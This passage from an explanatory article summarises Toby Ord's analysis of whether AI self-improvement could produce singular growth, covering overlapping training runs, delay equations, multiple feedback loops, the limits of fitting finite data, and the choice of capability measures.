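In Ord's basic model, each loop starts after the previous one ends, but AI companies start training new models before earlier ones are finished. Suppose a company starts a training run every month and each run takes three months. It then produces 12 models a year. But a model that finishes in March can only help with runs that start in March or later, and those finish in June at the earliest. The longest chain in which each model helps to build the next therefore grows by four models a year, the same as without overlap.

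Human generations overlap too, so Ord compares generation time to the average age of parents when their children are born. More frequent births make a population grow faster and more smoothly, but they don't make children grow up sooner. Similarly, frequent releases let a company use each improvement with less delay, but how long each improvement takes to lead to better research still matters.

An equation with a delay deals with the overlap directly:

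d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*(*t* − *T*))

The speed of AI progress now depends on how capable AI was a time *T* ago. If *T* is fixed at three months, progress over the next three months depends only on levels of ability that AI has already reached. Those levels are finite, so ability will still be finite three months from now, and the same argument applies to every three months after that. Growth can be faster than exponential, but it can't reach infinity in finite time unless the delay shrinks towards zero. Ord's conclusion therefore doesn't depend on AI advancing in separate, ordered generations.

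### Many loops at once

A harder problem is that AI development has many feedback loops, each with its own generation time. Ord estimates that improving the software around a model, such as its instructions and tools, can take seconds, while developing a better method of initial training takes months and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. If the fastest loop sets the generation time, a minimum of a few seconds hardly limits a takeoff.

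Ord replies that the fast loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research. An agent that kept redesigning its own tools would probably run out of improvements after finding some, because the underlying model would stay the same. Suppose better tools can make any model at most 50% better, and each new model takes 100 days and doubles ability. Even if the next model inherits all the gains from better tools, each generation is only three times as good as the last instead of twice. Three generations in a year then bring a 27-fold improvement instead of an 8-fold one, whether the tool changes take seconds or days.

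How much the fast loops can achieve between new models is an empirical question. If they allowed improvement by a factor of a thousand instead of 1.5, the long loop would hardly slow the first year of a takeoff. If companies automate the loops with the shortest delays first, as Davidson and colleagues expect, a takeoff could start fast and slow down as each loop in turn ran out of improvements.

### What finite data can show

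Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, propose a test for singular growth that a company could run on its own records. The test estimates *p*, the exponent in the growth equation, from how the speed of improvement rises with capability. If *p* stays above 1, their formula gives the latest possible date at which capability would become infinite. If *p* is 1 or below and other inputs are bounded, there is no singularity.

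But a measurement covers only the abilities AI has reached so far, and the outcome also depends on what happens at all higher levels. Ord argues that without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, data from a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. The following growth rates show the problem. The first series rises by the same amount each month and never becomes infinite. The second follows the equation with *p* = 3.

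| Month | Steadily rising growth rate | Singular growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 15% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 17.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 20% | 50% |
| 6 | 22.5% | Infinite |

After three months, the two series differ by less than two percentage points. Real measurements, such as METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic, are much less precise than that. By the time the two series clearly differed, little time would be left to respond.

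Jafari and colleagues also translate limits on power, cooling and data transfer into ceilings on improvement. These ceilings, like a minimum generation time, are a better reason to rule out a singularity than an estimate of *p*, because they apply at levels of ability nobody has observed. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and reinforcement learning.

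Whether growth looks faster than exponential can also depend on the choice of measure. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, which is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown roughly exponentially. Switching between a quantity and its logarithm doesn't change whether growth is singular, meaning that it reaches infinity in a finite time, because if a quantity becomes infinite, so does its logarithm.

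Some measures can become infinite without anything remarkable happening. If an AI system stopped making mistakes on one kind of task, its average time between failures would be infinite, but its success rate would only reach 100%. Ord warns that METR's time horizon, which tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete, behaves somewhat like this. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at tasks like those in the test, but it could still be worse than people at learning from experience or having original ideas.
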